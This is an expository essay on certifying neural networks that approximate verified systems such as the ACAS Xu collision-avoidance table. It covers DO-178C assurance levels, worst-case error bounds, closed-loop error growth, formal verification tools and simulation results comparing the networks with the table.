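# Should Regulators Accept Learned Models That Only Approximate a Verified System?

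## What it means to replace a validated system with a learned approximation

A learned approximation is a trained model, usually a neural network, that imitates an existing table, algorithm or simulator but doesn't match it exactly. Engineers build such imitations for aircraft, medical devices and road vehicles, mostly because the original (the reference system) takes too much memory or runs too slowly. A regulator who trusts the original then has to decide what evidence would justify replacing it with the imitation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the table behind ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. A much smaller neural network can replace the table, but it gets some of the entries wrong.

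A system is verified when someone has shown that it meets its specification, and validated when someone has shown that it does what its users need. A system can be one without the other, and a copy that behaves differently does not automatically have either status. The difference in behavior can be measured, at least in principle. If f(x) is the reference system's output for an input x, and g(x) is the network's, the approximation error at x is |f(x) − g(x)|. The average error over a set of tests can be tiny while the error at an untested input is large. A worst-case bound is stronger than an average because it is a proven number ε such that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a stated domain. When the output is a choice from a short list, such as "turn left" or "no action", there is no useful distance between answers, so engineers count disagreements instead.

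### Why replace a system that works

In the collision-avoidance case, the reason for using a learned model is to save memory. Another common reason is speed. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a cruise-altitude adviser in which a compact network replaces a computationally heavy algorithm. A neural network with fixed weights also uses the same time and memory on every run, which suits systems that must produce a result by a deadline. Some developers also want a model that they can later adjust to one user, for instance by training it further on a single patient's records. But every adjustment moves the network away from the system it copied, so any comparison the regulator relied on at approval no longer describes the product in use.

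The simplest alternative is to keep the original system and buy better hardware. For the ACAS Xu table, the shortfall is roughly a factor of eight, which is small by the standards of consumer electronics. The decision logic would stay exactly as the regulator approved it. But aviation hardware needs its own assurance under the DO-254 standard, and a system meant as a drop-in replacement loses much of its appeal if airlines must change the computer too. The factor of eight also understates the problem, because it applies to a table that engineers had already reduced by a factor of about 180. Christensen and colleagues put the raw output of the underlying optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes.

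Plain data compression is another option. The same researchers estimate that, in one of their two test systems, a simple binary format would cut each entry in the partial tables stored beside their networks from about 280 bytes to 17, with no loss of information. So it seems fair for a regulator to ask first whether changes to hardware or storage would be enough, since either could make it unnecessary to argue about approximation error.

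### How regulators approve conventional software

The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published jointly. It is not law. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents it as an acceptable means of showing compliance, though not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) does the same, and requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. An applicant with a neural network may therefore propose another means of compliance, but must show that it is as good.

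DO-178C requires developers to meet more objectives when a software failure could do more harm. Safety engineers analyse what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed, then assign the software a design assurance level from A to E. *DesCert* (2022), a work on building assurance arguments for such software, lists these levels by the severity of the failure.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
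|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The objectives follow a chain from requirements to code and tests. Suppose an aircraft needs a warning when it descends too low with its wheels up. The developer writes a high-level requirement that the system shall sound a warning below 500 feet if the landing gear is up. They then derive a low-level requirement, precise enough to code from, to set the warning flag when altitude is less than 500 and gear status is "up". A programmer implements this as an if-statement with two conditions. For traceability, documents link the requirement and the line of code to each other and to the tests, so that a reviewer can start anywhere and find the rest.

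The developer then derives tests from the requirements rather than from the code, and checks which parts of the code those tests exercised. This check is called structural coverage analysis. At level C, every statement has to run at least once. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Three tests meet this criterion for the warning: low with gear up (warning), high with gear up (silence), and low with gear down (silence). The analysis is useful because it finds code that no requirements-based test reaches. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that such code means either that a requirement is missing or that the program does something nobody specified.

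These steps support the claims that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else. The second claim is important because aircraft safety assessments put no number on software reliability, as the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *AFE 87* (2020) points out. These assessments assign hardware parts a failure rate, but for software they assume that an appropriately rigorous process makes design errors unlikely enough to ignore. The institute's machine learning project included Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell, Thales, NASA and the FAA, so the report's account is about as close as the industry has come to officially describing its own practice.

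### What happens when the software is a neural network

The first thing lost is a detailed set of requirements. A developer who trains a network to recognise pedestrians has examples but no written definition of a pedestrian. AVSI concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the system will receive. A learned approximation is in a better position than most machine learning, because the reference system supplies the right answer for any input an engineer tries. But the developer still cannot break "agree with the reference" down into smaller requirements that correspond to parts of the network.

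Learned models have a traceability problem. A reviewer can point to the number 500 in the toy example, but in a network trained to give the same warning, the threshold emerges from all the weights together and no single weight represents it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through the DO-178C objectives one at a time and judged traceability unachievable for a trained model.

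Coverage also fails, because a single test can achieve it. The code that runs a network is a short series of loops that multiply and add, and the same lines run for every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen test input covered 100% of the code, and Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about neurons, all of which help process every input. Full coverage after one test cannot reveal missing requirements or hidden functions. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as the share of neurons that a test set activates beyond some threshold, but AVSI found that each study had defined its own measure and that these measures had little connection to each other or to the older ones.

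The code that fetches an entry from a lookup table is trivial, much like the code that runs a neural network, and a single run covers all of it. But an engineer can read and correct one table entry without changing the others, while changing one weight in a network may shift its answers across the whole range of inputs.

Ordinary testing is less effective on a network for a related reason. In conventional code, one test can represent all the inputs that follow the same branch. A network's inputs have no such obvious grouping, and AVSI warns that slight changes to an input can produce unexpected and wrong outputs.

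Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet the existing rules at level D. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, from which programmers then write code. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage at level D, so neither problem arises. This is a sound reading of the standard, but it works because the standard requires little where a failure would be minor. The same approach needs compromises at level C. The same group's *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) relies on testing the network to show that these requirements are correct, and leaves structural coverage of the network code out of scope as unrepresentative. Aviation has no agreed route for levels A and B.

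AVSI concluded that the current standards are still necessary for machine learning but not sufficient. Its report pointed to a more abstract scheme, the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA have supported. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) give its three properties in *ML meets aerospace*. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. An applicant may argue for these properties by any convincing method. Agreement with a reference system is evidence of correctness if the reference defines the intended behaviour, but whether it does varies a great deal from case to case.

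### Three situations that the debate often merges

Sometimes the reference system is an exact specification, which is how Christensen and colleagues treat the collision-avoidance table. On this view, the table defines the right advisory, so any disagreement with it is an error, and checking every entry amounts to exhaustive testing against requirements. But treating the table as the specification is a choice, since the table is itself a thinned-out version of a larger calculation. That choice doesn't establish whether the table was a good guide to avoiding collisions.

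More often the reference is an algorithm that people trust despite its known errors, such as an insulin-dosing program or a simulation of blood flow with a record of use. An exact copy would reproduce the original's errors. If the learned model disagrees with the reference, the disagreement could be a new fault, a harmless difference or an improvement. Comparing the two outputs can't show which, so someone has to look at patients or measurements.

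Sometimes no verified reference exists. For example, nobody has a correct algorithm for recognising pedestrians that a network could approximate, so developers compare the network with human labels, a competent human driver or an earlier model. Those comparisons can be informative, but none of these standards has been through the kind of verification that made the reference worth matching in the other cases.

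Much confusion comes from applying an argument that holds in one of these cases to another. If the original system is the specification, a model that matches it 99% of the time has a known defect rate. If the original is merely trusted, the 99% measures only similarity, and what that similarity means for safety is still unknown.

### Four positions on what to demand

One position is that regulators should judge the development process. This is closest to existing practice. Europe extends it to neural networks through learning assurance, which means planned activities to find and correct errors in the training process. The best argument for this position is that aviation became very safe while relying on process where it could not measure software reliability. The counterargument is that the old process earned this trust by making the product transparent, and documenting a training run well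 does not make a neural network transparent. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a similar concern at the FAA, which thinks a draft international standard for machine learning focuses too much on development and too little on the finished artefact.

Another position is to judge the system directly on evidence of how it behaves in use, without comparing it to the system it replaced. This measures what the public cares about, and it's the only position that applies unchanged when there is no reference system. The difficulty is the amount of testing it can require. If a system runs for N hours without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. Supporting a rate of one in a billion hours, the figure customary for catastrophic failures in airliners, would take three billion hours of failure-free operation under representative conditions. An advisory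 function, where a failure is a nuisance, can be allowed a higher failure rate and so needs far less testing.

If the new system must give the same output as the approved one for every possible input, the regulator has no residual error to evaluate and needs no statistics. This requirement is feasible when the inputs are finite and someone can check them all. Meeting it usually means storing corrections wherever the network is wrong, which uses up part of the memory that the network saved. Exact agreement is an odd requirement when the approved system is itself flawed, because it rules out improvements along with new faults.

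The remaining position accepts differences between the learned model and the original system but requires proof of a limit on them. Its supporters hold that a proof covers all inputs, while testing covers only a sample. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues take the related and stricter view that a network approximation cannot be certified for aircraft unless it can be exhaustively verified as safe. The proof of safety they ask for differs from a proof that the network stays close to the original, though the two often appear together.

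Either proof is hard to scale to large networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is efficient in every case, and puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. AVSI describes an early success on a version of the collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons, whereas a simple image-recognition example had 630,016. The limit is not fixed, because later tools ran hundreds of times faster and NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases. Proof has the best chance of working on small networks that imitate tables.

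None of the four has a settled threshold. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum written to inform the FAA, lists the evidence an applicant might supply but expressly leaves open how much would be enough at each level of criticality. For a worst-case bound, someone has to choose ε, and the right choice depends on how the aircraft or the patient's body responds to an error of that size.

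## What an error bound proves about safety

A worst-case bound ε on the difference between the reference system f and the network g covers every input in the domain, including untested ones. The domain usually contains infinitely many inputs, so engineers have to derive the bound by analysis rather than sampling, as *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (2022) does. Developers more often report the average error, or the percentage of cases in which the two systems agree. Those figures are easier to get, but they can be excellent even when the model fails on inputs where errors are dangerous. For example, a network that matches the reference exactly on 9,999 inputs and misses by 500 on one other has an average error of 0.05.

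Percentage agreement can also hide rare failures. Some aircraft pump nitrogen-enriched air into their fuel tanks to reduce the risk of an explosion, and certification involves simulating more than 10,000 flights to estimate how often the tanks are still flammable. The physics simulation is slow, so Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues, in *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, trained neural networks to imitate it. Their earlier network agreed with the simulation on 99.918% of flight minutes, and a newer ensemble, which averages several networks, on 99.973%. Although those figures are close, the earlier network missed 6.3% of the flammable minutes and the ensemble missed 1.4%. The published error rates imply that only about 0.7% of all minutes were flammable, so a model that labeled every minute non-flammable would still agree with the simulation about 99.3%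 of the time.

### When a bound preserves a decision

Many systems score each option and pick the best one. Suppose lower scores are better, and the reference system gives its preferred option A a score of s_A and the runner-up B a higher score of s_B. If the network's error on each score is at most ε, its score for A is at most s_A + ε and its score for B is at least s_B − ε. The network must still pick A if s_A + ε < s_B − ε, which means that the gap s_B − s_A is more than twice the error bound ε.

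Suppose A has a cost of 100, B has a cost of 103, and the network picks the one with the lower estimated cost. With an error bound of ε = 1, it estimates A at 101 or less and B at 102 or more, so it picks A. With ε = 2, it could estimate A at 102 and B at 101, and pick B. That would require it to overestimate A and underestimate B, and the bound gives no information about how often this happens.

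If the costs vary smoothly with the input, no positive ε preserves every decision. Somewhere between the states where A is best and the states where B is best, the two costs are equal, and near that point the gap is smaller than 2ε. A finite table is easier to handle because an engineer can list the entries with small gaps and check each one.

In these cases, the reference system also scores the two actions almost equally. If the network switches from A to B, B scores at most 2ε worse than A in the reference system. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if the score measures the right thing. The bound also applies to a single decision, and a system that makes a hundred decisions in an encounter could incur this loss a hundred times.

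### How small errors build up in a closed loop

A controller acts on an aircraft or a patient, and each action changes the next input. To see what this does to the error, run the reference controller and the network from the same starting state and follow the distance between the two paths. Write d_k for that distance after k steps. Two things contribute to the next distance. The existing difference grows or shrinks by a factor of at most L, which depends on how the controlled system responds. The network's new error adds at most b·ε, where b measures how strongly the controller's output moves the state. So

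d_(k+1) ≤ L·d_k + b·ε.

The paths start together, so after one step they are at most b·ε apart, after two steps b·ε(1 + L), and after three b·ε(1 + L + L²). This is a geometric series, and after N steps its sum is

d_N ≤ b·ε·(L^N − 1)/(L − 1).

When L is exactly 1, the formula becomes N·b·ε, so the errors simply add up.

With b = 1, ε = 0.01 and N = 50, the limit on the deviation is about 11.6 if L = 1.1 and 0.5 if L = 1. If L = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.1, however long the system runs, because a deviation of 0.1 would shrink by 0.01 at the next step, which is the most that the new error can add. The network is equally accurate in all three cases, so a regulator who knows only that ε = 0.01 can't tell whether the error is negligible or could cause a large deviation. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) makes the general point that small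 approximation errors alone do not normally guarantee that a controlled system stays stable or within its limits.

The formula gives a worst-case limit. It assumes that every error is as large as the bound allows and that all the errors push in the same direction, which real errors rarely do. A calculated limit of 11.6 is therefore a reason to investigate further, but doesn't show that the system is unsafe. L has to come from a study of the aircraft or patient, because no test of the network alone can measure it. For a copied insulin-dosing algorithm, L depends on how the patient's blood glucose responds to a slightly different dose.

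The derivation works less well for systems that choose from a short list of commands. A small error in the network's scores can change "turn left" to "turn right", which is a large difference in output. Engineers then have to analyze whole encounters. An early verifier called Reluplex proved useful properties of single outputs from the collision-avoidance networks, but researchers later found collisions when they analyzed the networks in closed loop, where each command affects the next input.

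### Designing a controller to tolerate the error

Researchers have gone furthest in turning error bounds into safety guarantees in the field of model predictive control. At each step, the controller computes the best sequence of actions over a short future period, subject to limits such as a maximum temperature. It applies the first action, measures the result and plans again. Solving the planning problem every time is slow, so engineers train a neural network to produce the first action directly.

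Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, chose the permitted error before training the network. They designed a controller that keeps the system safe even if each of its actions is off by up to that amount. To do this, the controller plans within tighter limits than the real ones. If a temperature must stay below 100 degrees and the disturbances could add 3 degrees by a certain step, the controller plans to stay below 97 at that step. A network that stays within the permitted error of this controller has the same guarantees, because the design already allows for disturbances as large as the network's error.

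They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor, allowing an error of up to 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranged from 0 to 2. They had no proof that the network met this limit everywhere, so they ran 34,980 simulations from random starting states and checked the error at every step. The error stayed within the limit throughout 99.87% of the runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample proportion is likely to be from the true one, gave them 99% confidence that the guarantee holds for at least 99% of starting states. The procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer, and the network ran over 200 times faster than the original controller.

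This guarantee leaves out up to one in a hundred starting states, which is far too many for a critical aircraft function. Still, the method made a usable error limit possible. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an older controller design would have required an error below 10⁻⁴¹, which no trained network could achieve.

Another approach replaces the random runs with an argument about distance. It relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change for a given change in input. Suppose that the network's error is at most ε_D at every training point, and that every state lies within a distance δ of one. Moving from the training point to the state changes the reference controller's output by at most L_f·δ and the network's by at most L_g·δ, where L_f and L_g are their Lipschitz constants. The error at the state is then at most

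ε_D + (L_f + L_g)·δ.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) bounds the error of a neural network that approximates a controller for a simulated reactor with four chemical concentrations. It limits the total error to 0.05 and allows 0.01 of that at the training points. With Lipschitz constants of about 3.15 and 3.5, every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training point, which took 6.4 million points. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a fifth concentration with the same range would multiply it by roughly 67.

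The resulting network ran about 35 times faster than the controller it copied. Over 16,000 simulated control steps, it broke no limits and its largest error was 0.00086, about 18 times its average error. The guaranteed bound of 0.05 was 58 times that largest error, a gap typical of methods that assume the steepest possible change everywhere. The proof is also weaker as applied here because the researchers estimated the reference controller's Lipschitz constant from 10,000 sampled points, and a sample can miss the point where the output changes fastest. A regulator should ask how the applicant obtained that constant before treating the rest of the proof as certain.

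Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, also fix the permitted error in advance, but they alternate between training and checking until the network meets that limit probabilistically rather than with certainty.

Designing a controller to tolerate error reduces its performance. Alsmeier and colleagues give a second example, a drone that moves up and down, with L = 1.05, b = 0.05 and a permitted thrust error of 3 newtons. Under the accumulation formula, with a small allowance for outside disturbances, the deviation could reach 9.41 after 29 steps, less than a second and a half of flight. To leave room for this deviation, the controller has to plan within an altitude range 31% narrower than the real one and a speed range 37% narrower. In these examples, the network imitates a controller the researchers designed to be cautious. An applicant who wants to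 copy an older, already approved controller has no such built-in margin and would have to work out afterwards how much error that controller can tolerate.

### Erring only on the safe side

Sometimes an error is dangerous in only one direction. If a vehicle overestimates its braking distance, it brakes early, but if it underestimates the distance, it may crash. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) trained networks that can never underestimate the reference function. They tested the method on an aircraft simulation code, and two of the three were on secondment from Airbus.

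The proof requires the reference function to be monotonic, meaning that its output never falls when an input rises. Braking distance, for example, is monotonic in speed. The developer divides the speeds into bands and builds the network so that its output never falls as speed rises. For the band from 50 to 60, the developer makes the network's output at 50 at least the true braking distance at 60. At any speed in the band, the network's output is then at least its output at 50, which is at least the true distance at 60, which is at least the true distance at that speed. The same argument works in every band, and with several inputs the bands become boxes. A network with no negative weights and suitable activation functions is monotonic by construction, so the developer only has to check a finite list of points.

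In the aircraft case, a simulation computes a number from six inputs, and whether the aircraft takes a certain action depends on how that number compares with a threshold. When the overestimating network replaces the simulation, the aircraft takes the action less often, but only when doing so is safe. The network stores about 17,000 numbers, an order of magnitude fewer than the data behind it.

The guarantee made the network much less accurate. An ordinary network had a typical error (root mean square) of 3.3, but it overestimated the reference only 65% of the time. The guaranteed network had a typical error of 309. Gauffriau and colleagues also tried adding 300 to the targets of an ordinary network, which gave an error of 303 and no underestimates in their tests. The test results were nearly identical, so the advantage of the more elaborate method was the proof. They judged the accuracy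 acceptable for this use, where an error means the aircraft doesn't take an action it could safely have taken.

One-sided bounds don't help where overestimates and underestimates are both harmful, as with insulin doses. If the first network never underestimates, a developer can train a second that never overestimates. The true value then lies between their outputs, but someone still has to choose a dose within that range.

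### How engineers compute a bound

Xiang and Shao, in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, find the worst difference between two networks by joining them into one. They feed the same input to both networks and add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. The task is then to find the range of the combined network's outputs over a region of inputs, which a number of tools already do for single networks.

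The simplest way to bound the difference between two networks is to pass ranges through each one, layer by layer. This is quick but gives loose bounds. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and both networks happen to output x. Each output ranges from 0 to 1, and subtracting one range from the other gives −1 to 1, although the real difference is always zero. The range is too wide because the subtraction doesn't account for both outputs depending on the same x. If the engineer splits the inputs at 0.5 and treats each half separately, the computed range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5, and more splits shrink it further.

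Modern verifiers improve on both parts of this. The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces plain ranges with straight-line bounds that track how the output depends on the input. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), if the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the region and tries again, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

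Xiang and Shao also used their bound to carry a safety proof from one network to another. They compressed several of the ACAS Xu networks and checked a safety property on the smaller versions, after enlarging the unsafe region by the error bound, ε, to allow for the difference. For one network, with ε = 0.0041, the check took a third of a second instead of 29 seconds and proved the original safe. For another, with ε = 0.0927, the result was "uncertain", although a direct check that took almost eight minutes showed the original was safe. A bound can transfer a safety proof only when the system that was checked stays more than ε away from the unsafe region.

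The work grows with the size of the network because units of a common type, the ReLU, can each be on or off. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off), so 300 of them have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rule out most of these without checking each one, but they can't always rule out enough. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two such networks stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete, so, as with checking the properties of a single network, no known method is efficient in every case. Requiring only that both networks always make the same choice doesn't avoid the problem, because *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that this task is coNP-complete too.

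Verification tools perform better in practice than that suggests. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems had a time limit of just under two minutes, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters.

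That last figure can mislead because most of these problems test only whether a network's answer changes when one particular input, such as an image, is altered slightly, while a worst-case bound has to hold over the whole domain. One set of competition problems covers every state of a controlled system, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. Even local checks can take too long. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, with about 17 minutes allowed for each.

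A computed bound also depends on software that may be wrong. The organisers counted one incorrect result from the winning tool and 94 from the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers had an AI system write it over two months. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important how the tool was written. They also warn that many verifiers use exact real numbers in their model of the network, while computers round at every step, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

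### What testing can show instead

If nobody can compute an error bound, the applicant has to rely on trials. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n. If each hour of operation counts as a trial, a target of one failure per billion hours requires about three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years.

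Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways round this at NASA and found none that worked for flight control. If the failure probability is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. Another idea is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program from which testers had removed six bugs. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

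Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that runs rarely in service but quickly in a test. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. They set this exception aside because a flight-control system handles at least ten inputs a second. It is worth reconsidering for a small neural network, which takes very little computation to run. Three billion hours at ten inputs a second is about 10¹⁴ inputs, and a thousand processors that each evaluated a million inputs a second could compare the network with a table on that many inputs in about 30 hours. But successive inputs during a flight resemble each other and don't count as independent trials. The comparison would also show only that the network agrees with the table, whereas Butler and Finelli were concerned with whether the software behaves correctly.

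The inputs also have to resemble those in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for a different one. They don't think the billion-hour target is excessive, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets, as aviation does, when the rest of the safety assessment uses them.

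Littlewood and Strigini give another reason why ordinary software is hard to test. Its output can jump between neighbouring inputs, so a success at one input proves nothing about the next. The output of a neural network with a known Lipschitz constant can't change faster than the constant allows, so each test also limits the output at nearby inputs. This let Alsmeier and colleagues use 6.4 million points to draw a conclusion about every state in between. The advantage is lost if the system then converts the output into a choice between options, because the choice can still jump.

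### What no bound covers

An error bound limits how far the network g can be from the reference system f, but the reference may be wrong. If t is the right answer at some input, then |g − t| ≤ |f − t| + ε. If the reference is wrong by 50 and ε is 1, the network is wrong by between 49 and 51. A tight bound therefore guarantees that the network reproduces the reference's large faults along with its correct answers. The closed-loop guarantees similarly assume that the engineers' equations describe the real reactor or drone to within a stated disturbance.

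The bound also applies only within its domain. In the fuel-tank study, maintenance flights began with unusual oxygen levels. When Heidari and colleagues left those flights out of the training data, the networks in their ensemble disagreed much more on them than on ordinary flights. Such disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace a limit because the researchers found that ensembles were occasionally overconfident. A simple range check will catch an altitude or speed beyond the stated limits, but not a strange combination of ordinary values. A table has no entry for a state outside its grid, so its designers must decide what should happen there, whereas a network returns a number for any input without indicating whether ε still applies.

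## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table replaced by neural networks

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored to succeed TCAS, which large airliners carry today. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft, and researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the part of it that advises turns. Those networks became one of the most popular test cases for verification tools, so there is unusually good evidence about what each kind of test or proof can establish.

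### How engineers compute the table

The designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. Once a second, the system issues an advisory, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that advisory. The designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They assign small penalties to alerts and reversals of direction, because pilots won't accept a system that keeps interrupting them.

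Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the equation that turns these penalties into a score for each advisory a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward or penalty, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum runs over the advisories available in each one. Before the flight, a computer sets every score to zero, then applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the scores settle. In the air, the system only looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score.

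The result is the best policy for the chosen penalties, but it may still allow collisions. If the penalty were 10,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an alert, the system would not issue an alert that reduced the chance of a near-collision by less than one in 10,000.

A state in the ACAS Xu table has seven components: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system chooses from five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action, and the others are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The grid has 120 million states, so even the thinned-out table has 600 million scores and takes over 2 gigabytes. An eighth component with ten possible values would make the table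 ten times larger.

Storing only the best advisory for each state would take about 45 megabytes, since three bits are enough to distinguish five advisories. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that anything under 120 megabytes would suit older avionics. But the system also needs each advisory's score. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages the scores over several states the aircraft might be in, and when there are several intruders, it has to combine the scores for each one.

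### From one network to 45

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes a single network trained to reproduce the table's scores. It had about 600,000 parameters and took 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. The researchers therefore penalised the network more heavily for errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. With this penalty, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, up from 72–74% with ordinary training.

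The network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.07% of all states, but in 6–10% of the states where the table advised a turn. The overall rate is lower because it includes the states where the table advised no turn, where the network differed from it less often.

The single network also took about 50 times as long as a table lookup. In the 2018 work, Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has about 11,000 parameters, and only one runs at a time. The set is about as large as the single network and slightly faster than the table.

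### Fewer near-collisions than the table

In 2016, Julian and colleagues tested the single network on 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, weighted by how likely each encounter was. They compared it with the original table and with "origami" tables, which save space by exploiting symmetries and merging parts that are nearly alike.

| Version | Size | States with a different advisory | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
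|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | over 2 GB | – | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, least loss | 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, more loss | 447 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% | 0.68% |
| Origami, most loss | 173 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% | 1.18% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% |

The network had 18% fewer near-collisions than the table it copied, with fewer alerts and fewer reversals. A regulator who insisted on exact agreement would have rejected the network and kept the table, which did worse on all three measures. The rate of disagreement was also a poor guide to safety in this test. One origami table changed almost 6% of the advisories and had fewer near-collisions, though it achieved this by alerting more often.

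The researchers think the network did better because it is continuous. The table snaps each measurement to the nearest grid point, which can delay an alert until the aircraft crosses into the next cell. In one simulated encounter, the network issued a left-turn alert slightly earlier than the table did. The aircraft following the network passed in front of the intruder, while the one following the table turned too late, reversed, and had a near-collision.

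This is a good argument against treating the table as the definition of correct behavior, but it doesn't justify accepting the network because it resembles the table. The approved system's safety record applies to a copy only to the extent that the copy behaves the same way, and here the supposed benefit comes from the differences. An applicant who claims an improvement needs direct evidence of it, as for any new design. The simulation provides some, but its encounters concentrated on near misses, and the researchers wanted a broader set before concluding that the network alerts less. It would also be worth testing the table with smoother interpolation, which ACAS Xa already uses. If that removed the late alerts, the developer could have the improvement without the network.

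The follow-up gives further reason for caution. In 2018, Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with an updated table and the new set of 45 networks. The table had 1.472 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters and the networks had 1.846, about 25% more. The networks also reversed direction in 4.75% of encounters, compared with 2.70% for the table.

The researchers found two causes. First, the table abruptly penalizes declaring "clear of conflict" while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, and a continuous network blurred the edge of that region. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output, which reduced the rate to 1.564. Second, the special training penalty had widened the gaps between the best advisory's score and the others, so the small adjustments the system makes to scores in flight no longer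 changed the network's choice when they should have. Correcting this reduced the rate to 1.451.

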